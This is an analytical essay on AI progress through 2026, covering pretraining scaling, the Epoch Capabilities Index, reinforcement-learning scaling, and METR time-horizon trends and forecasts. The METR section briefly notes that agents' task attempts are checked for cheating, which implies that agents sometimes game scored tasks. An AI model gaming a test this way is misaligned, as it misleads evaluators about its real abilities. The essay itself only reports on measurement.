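Several commentators had nevertheless inferred a general AI slowdown from disappointing pretraining results. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, saw mounting evidence that the period of explosive growth might be ending. The Obsolete Newsletter distinguished a plateau in pretraining from a wall for deep learning, but still expected AI to improve more slowly than before. However, Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend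 in its capabilities index to early 2024, several months before the reports about Orion.

The financial predictions also did badly. Marcus expected price wars to keep revenue low, but Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Marcus also predicted that profits would be elusive, but revenue figures don't show whether they were.

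Marcus was more accurate about strategy. In February 2025 he wrote that OpenAI would turn from pure scaling to longer reasoning and large amounts of synthetic data, and that "the death of pure scaling is not the death of AI". Sutskever took a similar view. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the period from 2026 as an age of research. Developers did come to rely much more on new methods, but they also kept scaling both pretraining and the stages that follow it.

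### Better models from smaller runs

Others made the opposite mistake of treating rising benchmark scores as proof that pretraining was going well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the models trained with the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their smaller competitors.

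OpenAI had found its largest runs difficult. The staff who trained GPT-4.5 said in their talk that no single cluster had enough chips, so they had to spread the work over several. One fault crashed the run only once in a hundred or a thousand steps, so it was easy to dismiss and hard to find. At one stage the run was estimated to need two more years. Reuters had also heard of delays and disappointing results at several laboratories. Chen told Kantrowitz that it was normal to stop, examine and restart the runs for all of OpenAI's large models. These accounts are compatible, and they are better evidence of hard engineering than of a failure of the scaling law.

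A much larger run would also have taken chips away from OpenAI's other work. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of earlier generations, its pretraining would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that such a run would probably have occupied about half of them for three months. Josh You thought this would have been "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments.

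Applying the new reasoning methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would also have been slow, because each experiment takes longer on a bigger model and the methods need many carefully prepared problems. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding, and from customers who had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore put as much later training as it could into a smaller base model.

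Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, with more of it going to experiments. But GPT-5's training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which used roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP if it had ten times GPT-4's compute. Someone who relied on the old pattern to infer the size of GPT-5's pretraining run from the steady rise in model scores would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of at least four.

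## Reasoning models and the faster capability trend after 2024

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which scored 11 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Less than six months later, GPT-5 scored another 12 points higher, even though it took less compute to train. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning for reasoning. The frontier as a whole began to improve faster in 2024. A scaling curve for pretraining could not have predicted this, because it doesn't cover later stages of training.

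### How the index works

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a trend over several years, since weak models get almost nothing right on it and strong ones almost everything. The ECI therefore combines many benchmarks, 37 of them when Todd described it in spring 2026. The method comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out a version of it for a companion index of mathematics. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

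P = 1/(1 + e^(-a_j·(θ_i - b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a_j is 1, a model succeeds 50% of the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all known results. It can then compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as other models were run on both tests.

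Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point and the size of a point are therefore arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call one model 10% better than another. Comparing slopes in different years also assumes that a point represents the same difference in capability near 130 as near 150. The scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 124 to 131 for GPT-4o.

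### The bend in the trend

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before. It dated the speed-up, a 90% increase in the slope, to April 2024. METR's time horizon shows a smaller speed-up in the same year.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the finding more thoroughly with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others included a quadratic, an exponential, a line with one bend, and a pair of independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all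 others.

A curve with more adjustable constants will usually fit past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they started with the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to rely mainly on the average error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. One way used only record-setting models, and another filled in values for every day so that a month with many releases would not look like a month of fast progress.

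Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and the pair of straight lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any single measure, however, several curves that bend upwards also predicted well. Epoch AI therefore could not determine a precise growth rate, and these curves would give very different forecasts five years ahead.

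WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change.

Epoch AI warns that its conclusion may not apply to AI abilities in general. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies had deliberately worked on them. Progress may have been slower in subjects where answers are harder to check.

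The bend is oddly early, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September 2024. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* noticed the same problem with the time horizon, where 95% of the estimated break dates fell before the middle of May. The method probably explains much of this, because it fits a line that can bend but not jump. A straight line through Epoch AI's record scores for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models, and is already 4.7 points higher in September 2024. The two lines meet 4.7/(14 - 6) years earlier, or about seven months, in February 2024. The fitted bend therefore tends to fall well before the release of the first reasoning model.

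Some of the early speed-up still seems to be real. The best score of a non-reasoning model hardly moved between March 2023 and February 2024, but it rose from 126.5 to 137.6 over the following twelve months, nearly as fast as the trend for reasoning models. The slope of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is therefore an average of a flat year and a fast one, though the flat year is doubtful because the interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. Epoch AI says the division into two groups is not clean. Within a few months, developers started to use more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer.

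### Equal loss, unequal ability

Comparing models with the same pretraining loss isolates the later stages of training better. Kaplan did this in December 2026, using the losses that OpenAI had just published and Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The table gives the figures reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) alongside Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version | Score on Epoch AI's version |
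|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's, although one would predict the same ability for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 from their losses alone. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

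GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points without any reasoning training, so loss still matters. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but no maximum. A good base model is already useful after ordinary post-training, but nobody can predict from its loss how much reinforcement learning will further improve it.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o3 also uses far more compute to answer a question and includes eleven months of other improvements.

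The Chinese company DeepSeek released two models less than four weeks apart. DeepSeek-V3 appeared in December 2024 and has an ECI score of 133.1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which started from the same base model, scored 139.7. The gain of 6.6 points is equivalent to more than a year of progress at the rate of non-reasoning models. It also took little compute. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained by this method alone, took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. Under the Chinchilla formula, 3.75% more pretraining compute would have lowered the reducible loss by about 0.6%.

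OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while its ECI score rose by 27 points. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning.

### A scaling curve for reinforcement learning

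A fixed reinforcement learning recipe can have its own scaling curve, but researchers produced a careful one only after the capability trend had already sped up. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to find such a curve. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, and every 100 training steps they had the model try each of these 16 times and recorded the average pass rate.

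A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and the researchers found that an S-shaped curve described it more reliably than a power law:

R = R₀ + (A - R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches as C, the compute for reinforcement learning, grows. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the researchers' best recipe, a run has made 50% of its gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times, so each doubling adds less than the one before.

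To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and extended the curve to 100,000. The actual pass rates followed the curve closely. The researchers did the same for a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitting up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extending to 45,000. These forecasts are useful but cover a fairly short range. They extend to two or three times the compute used for the fit, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Predicting the later part of a run from its earlier part is also easier than predicting a bigger model from smaller ones.

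*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests why longer forecasts are difficult. The plateau usually appears only late in training, after far more compute than most researchers can afford. Before that, a law in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute fits just as well as one with a plateau. In mathematics, both laws give reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used to fit them, while results for coding and planning vary more. But only one of the laws has a ceiling, so their predictions for very long runs diverge.

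Khatri and colleagues also tested which parts of the recipe change the ceiling. The formula that turns rewards into adjustments of the model did, and so did numerical precision. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so no amount of extra training at the lower precision would have caught up. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Most other choices, such as the order of the problems or how the computers divide the work, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

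These effects are not simply additive. When the researchers removed single components from their finished recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, apparently because other components made up for the loss. Small experiments can also favour the wrong choice. Models limited to shorter answers improved faster at first, but those allowed up to about 32,000 tokens later overtook them.

A ceiling of 0.61 applies to one model, one recipe and one collection of problems, and does not imply that the dated frontier trend will level off. Developers can start the next run with a better base model, harder problems or longer answers. The larger model in the study passed the smaller model's best result using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute as the smaller model. If developers move to a new curve before the old one flattens, the frontier trend can remain linear even though each run follows an S-shaped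 curve.

Developers can't maintain the trend by simply extending one reinforcement learning run, because a run near its ceiling has almost nothing left to gain, whereas a power law for pretraining always predicts some further improvement from more compute. The study therefore can't be used to predict how long the steeper trend will last. That prediction would require a law that combines pretraining compute, model size and the data for reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues list as future work.

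### A one-off gain or a lasting slope

When reasoning models first appeared, developers were spending very little on reinforcement learning and could increase that spending quickly. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. As long as an extra dollar achieved more there than in pretraining, a company had reason to make a one-time shift in spending toward reinforcement learning, until the returns were about equal.

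Growth in reinforcement learning compute has to slow, because once this stage uses as much compute as pretraining, it can't grow much faster than the company's whole training budget for long. Suppose it starts at 3.75% of pretraining compute, as it did for R1-Zero. Making it ten times larger raises total training compute by only a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8.

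Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, argues on these grounds that the speed-up may be temporary, because companies were expanding expensive new methods from very low starting points. Epoch AI cited an estimate for 2025 that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year. At that rate, it would have gone from 3.75% of pretraining compute to matching it in about six months. If growth then falls to fivefold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole, and scores rise with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, reinforcement learning should add less than a quarter as many points a year as before.

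No such slowdown has appeared in the scores. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the record on the ECI rose 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose 14.9 points a year. The simplest version of the catch-up argument therefore looks wrong, at least for those 21 months.

However, other causes may have sustained the trend as the first gains ran out. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall much faster in February 2026, which could have supported the trend from then on. This can't explain the months before, when the record was still rising at the same pace. Better reinforcement learning recipes probably helped in that period, since they can raise the ceiling without more compute.

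### OpenAI first, Anthropic later

By November 2026 many people believed that AI had begun to speed up AI research, particularly at Anthropic. nostalgebraist used the breakdown by company to question whether this explained Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's slope had doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025, but no company's slope had quadrupled. OpenAI's change came before AI agents were good enough to help much with research, so nobody attributes it to them. Anthropic's later change could have the same cause, large-scale reasoning training.

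Epoch AI's scores roughly support this account of Anthropic. The company's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5. If the second period instead ends at Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, six weeks after Fable 5, the rate is only 18 points a year, so the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the choice of models.

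Anthropic's timeline doesn't easily fit nostalgebraist's explanation. The company was already selling a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but the slope of its capability trend changed more than half a year later. The explanation could still be right if Anthropic trained its first reasoning models on a small scale and expanded the method afterwards, but outsiders don't know how much compute it used for this training.

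People who had inside access to the company support the rival explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers are very uncertain.

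dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores with different models and trend lines. METR had argued against a single jump and for a slope about twice as steep. A jump at Mythos, the powerful model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double speed.

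METR is also confident, in a sentence dprkay quotes, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can greatly expand reinforcement learning by moving chips from pretraining, without changing how fast its total compute grows. dprkay lists other possibilities, including noise in the scores and the hiring of more researchers. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mention hiring as a major factor, and another favours a cause unrelated to AI that Anthropic redacted.

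In spring 2026, estimates of how much AI helps researchers were too low to explain a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Todd is sceptical because an earlier METR study found that programmers greatly overestimate such gains. He prefers an estimate of 1.6 times by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. *My picture of the present in AI* gives the same figure for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Research also needs compute for experiments, so Todd calculates that 1.6 times the productivity would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That would raise Anthropic's old rate of 12 points a year to 14 or 15, well short of the 18 to 22 that followed. Anthropic estimates that even a fourfold gain in productivity would not quite double the pace.

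The models have improved a lot since then, so the effect is probably larger now. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, looked for signs of it in data that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens as in July, and the amount of code per person had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a doubling at Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are nearly as good and should have had a similar effect. The argument has some force, but a chip shortage could limit the number of experiments while AI makes each one more useful.

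If AI assistance caused Anthropic's break, OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time as its researchers benefit from similar tools, and Anthropic's should keep getting steeper because each better model would speed up work on the next. If reasoning training was the cause, OpenAI has already had its speed-up. The latest evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index in December, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. A commenter there judged that score to be on the existing trend.

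## Extending METR's time-horizon trend into the future

Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon has a familiar unit, hours of human work, so forecasters can extend its trend to predict when AI will manage a task that takes a person a week or a month. Many did so in 2025, and their answers depended mostly on which models they fitted the trend to, because the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but about every four months since 2024. By late 2026 the faster trend had proved much more accurate, though nobody knows how long it can last.

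### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI agents on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. To find out how hard a task is, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of their times when they succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it often uses an expert's estimate. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers check these attempts for cheating and fit a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

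P = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

P is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, H is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR's figures for GPT-5 are a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These imply that b is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 would succeed at an eight-hour task about 26% of the time.

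The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's professionals start each task without any background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

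### The choice of window

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only six models. In January 2026 METR published a revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which added long tasks and dropped some flawed ones. In the revision, the doubling time was about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone.

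METR updated the tasks again in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week. The report put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The table extends each rate for two years from a horizon of 40 hours, counting 167 hours as a month of work.

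| Basis of the rate | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of 2019–2025 | 7 months | 11-fold | 2.6 months of work |
| Models of 2024–2025 | 4 months | 64-fold | 15 months |
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 102-fold | 24 months |
| Models of 2025 only | 3 months | 256-fold | 61 months |

After only two years, the time horizons projected from the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of 24. The three-month rate comes from a single year of releases, so a few models could change it a lot. The seven-month rate is also open to doubt, because most of the period it covers came before reasoning models.

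### A shortage of long tasks

The estimates became less precise as the models improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an agent fails so few of the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

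METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, although only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update contains much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

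The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours. Such an error would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had recruited better people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

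Multiplying the horizon by the same factor can also require different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The frontier horizon rose through much of this easier range between GPT-4o in May 2024, at about 9 minutes, and o3 in April 2025, at 92 minutes, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. It can't explain the rapid growth since then, because the best models' horizons are now far above 30 minutes.

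### Why extend the line directly

Extending the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic chart requires only a starting point and a slope. It doesn't require knowing how much of the growth came from chips, data, better recipes or reinforcement learning. The total can be steadier than its parts because when one slows, another may speed up. There is some evidence for this argument, since the time horizon kept growing exponentially while developers moved from plain pretrained models to chatbots and then to reasoning models.

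A detailed model needs a numerical estimate of each cause and of how the causes interact, and an error in any estimate can spoil the forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has such a model of the automation of AI research. METR's *Notes* describes a simplified version by Thomas Kwa that still has eight parameters.

But the errors of the separate causes cancel out only if the causes are fairly independent. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the experiments that lead to better recipes all need compute. If growth in compute slows, all three could slow together, and a line fitted to years of rapid investment would not predict the slowdown.

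### The effect of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to estimate how much the trend would then slow. They assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A·C)

Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β)·E^λ

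If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as recipes improve, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, then

growth rate of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·(growth rate of research compute)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the recipe stays the same. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

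The model assumes that compute, not the supply of human or artificial researchers, limits research. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, using rough figures for OpenAI, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed fixed-recipe scaling curves with the time horizon on the vertical axis. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in scale, and estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. One common slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well, especially after they corrected for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The curves flatten a little at the top, and they don't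 consider two families decisive.

They also use this slope to separate the effects of recipes and compute in the dated trend. The horizon grew faster than compute alone would explain, and they attribute the rest to algorithmic efficiency, which they estimate improved 3.5-fold a year. This is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, but its 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Delays are longer for higher targets because more of the doublings they require fall in the slow period. If the flattening of the curves is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed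 by seven years instead of two.

The faster trend since 2024 fits this model badly. With a slope of 0.454, doubling the horizon every four months requires effective compute to grow almost 100-fold a year. Training compute grew about fivefold a year, so algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow about 20-fold a year. The slope was estimated from models trained without reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the poor fit may mainly be due to this new training stage changing the relation between compute and horizon.

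### A shift or a new slope

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, argued in 2025 that the faster growth came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in its use of compute. Nesov thought this catch-up was almost complete in Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5. On this view, the line shifts once and then continues at its old slope.

For example, if the horizon doubles every four months for two years, it gains six doublings instead of the 3.4 at the old rate. If it then returns to doubling every seven months, it stays 18 months ahead of the old line. Nesov expected the total lead to be less than a year. A later shortage of very large data centres would roughly cancel that lead, because five-gigawatt sites would probably arrive between 2029 and 2031 instead of in 2028.

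The shift is already larger than that. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2.3 hours, then at about 3.5 hours on the revised task set. At the old rate, those figures would have grown to between 10 and 15 hours by November 2026. A horizon of 40 hours is 10 to 14 months ahead of that, in addition to any lead GPT-5 already had. Nesov could still be right about the mechanism, since the argument does not depend on when the catch-up ends. But a forecaster who assumed in 2025 that the catch-up was nearly over would have been much too cautious.

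### Running costs

Another reason to expect a slowdown is that reasoning models are expensive to run. Toby Ord, whose pessimistic reading of scaling laws was described earlier, sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI agents is rising exponentially. If rising cost explains most of the gains, progress should slow as the cost of agents approaches that of the people they might replace.

*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, an analysis on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the opposite view. Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so a rising AI cost per task shows little unless it also rises as a share of the human cost. The analysis found no such rise in METR's data. Successful attempts at tasks near a frontier model's horizon cost roughly 3% as much as the human work.

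The analysis then counted a success only if the AI's cost stayed below a set fraction of the human cost. The horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024 with no limit, and the doubling time stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months with limits as low as 1/32 of the human cost.

Ord's result differs because he divides the most an agent may spend on a task by its 50% horizon. That budget has to cover the longest tasks the agent solves, which take people far longer than the horizon. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29 but needed a budget of over $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Redwood's objection seems right, although Redwood estimated the costs from token counts and list prices, and the tasks that agents solve may be unusually cheap. Including failed attempts raised the cost for some reasoning models but still gave no upward trend.

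Ord's concern also becomes less serious with time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly after a frontier model first reaches it, partly because smaller models can learn from the larger model's reasoning.

### The forecasts of 2025 and early 2026

Extrapolating from GPT-5's two measured horizons gives 31 to 47 hours by November 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, and at most 15 hours if it doubles every seven. The reported 40 hours is within the four-month range.

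In 2025 a METR researcher extended both trends to a time horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours. The recent trend reached it at the end of 2027 and the long-run trend at the end of 2029, and the researcher expected the recent trend to be more accurate. From 40 hours in November 2026, a time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach one month of work by the summer of 2027. If the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, the horizon would still reach that length by early 2028.

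The dates in the compute study now look too late because Whitfill and colleagues started from the seven-month trend. Models reached the one-week horizon before the projected slowdown in compute growth began. Their central claim, that horizon growth falls in proportion to compute growth, will remain untested until compute growth slows.

Some forecasts overestimated how fast time horizons would grow. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, AI 2027, used a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. A commenter in tdko's Shortform read an 80% horizon of four hours off the curve for the end of 2025 and doubted that any model would reach it. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by then, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. If its 50% and 80% horizons differed by the same factor as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was just under an hour, about a quarter of the forecast.

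Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low, then revised it to one that was too high. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40. After Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours, relying partly on a measurement whose uncertainty interval spanned more than a factor of ten. The time horizon reported in November was 40 hours, which is near the 80th percentile of the first forecast and well below the second.

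### Real work and longer projects

A week-long horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

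The comparison does not test METR's measurements directly, because the extrapolated horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index and some tasks that employees give to an AI may be impossible. But other evidence points the same way. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful.

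A constant gap would shift a forecast later without changing its slope. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be about a year and a half at the current rate. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, the METR trend will be a poor guide to the pace of progress in real work as well as its level.

Cotra doubts that the time horizon will make sense for much longer tasks. Debugging a failing test can't be divided among several people, because each step depends on the one before, but a month-long software project usually has parts that people can do in parallel. An agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself, so a one-year horizon would add little. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well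 may itself take two months. A colleague has proposed measuring how long a whole team would need instead.

The AI Futures Project has moved away from simply extrapolating the time horizon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI systems will be so good at research that a company would rather keep them than its best human researchers. They extrapolate the quality of AI systems' research judgement, the productivity gains staff report, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. These simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

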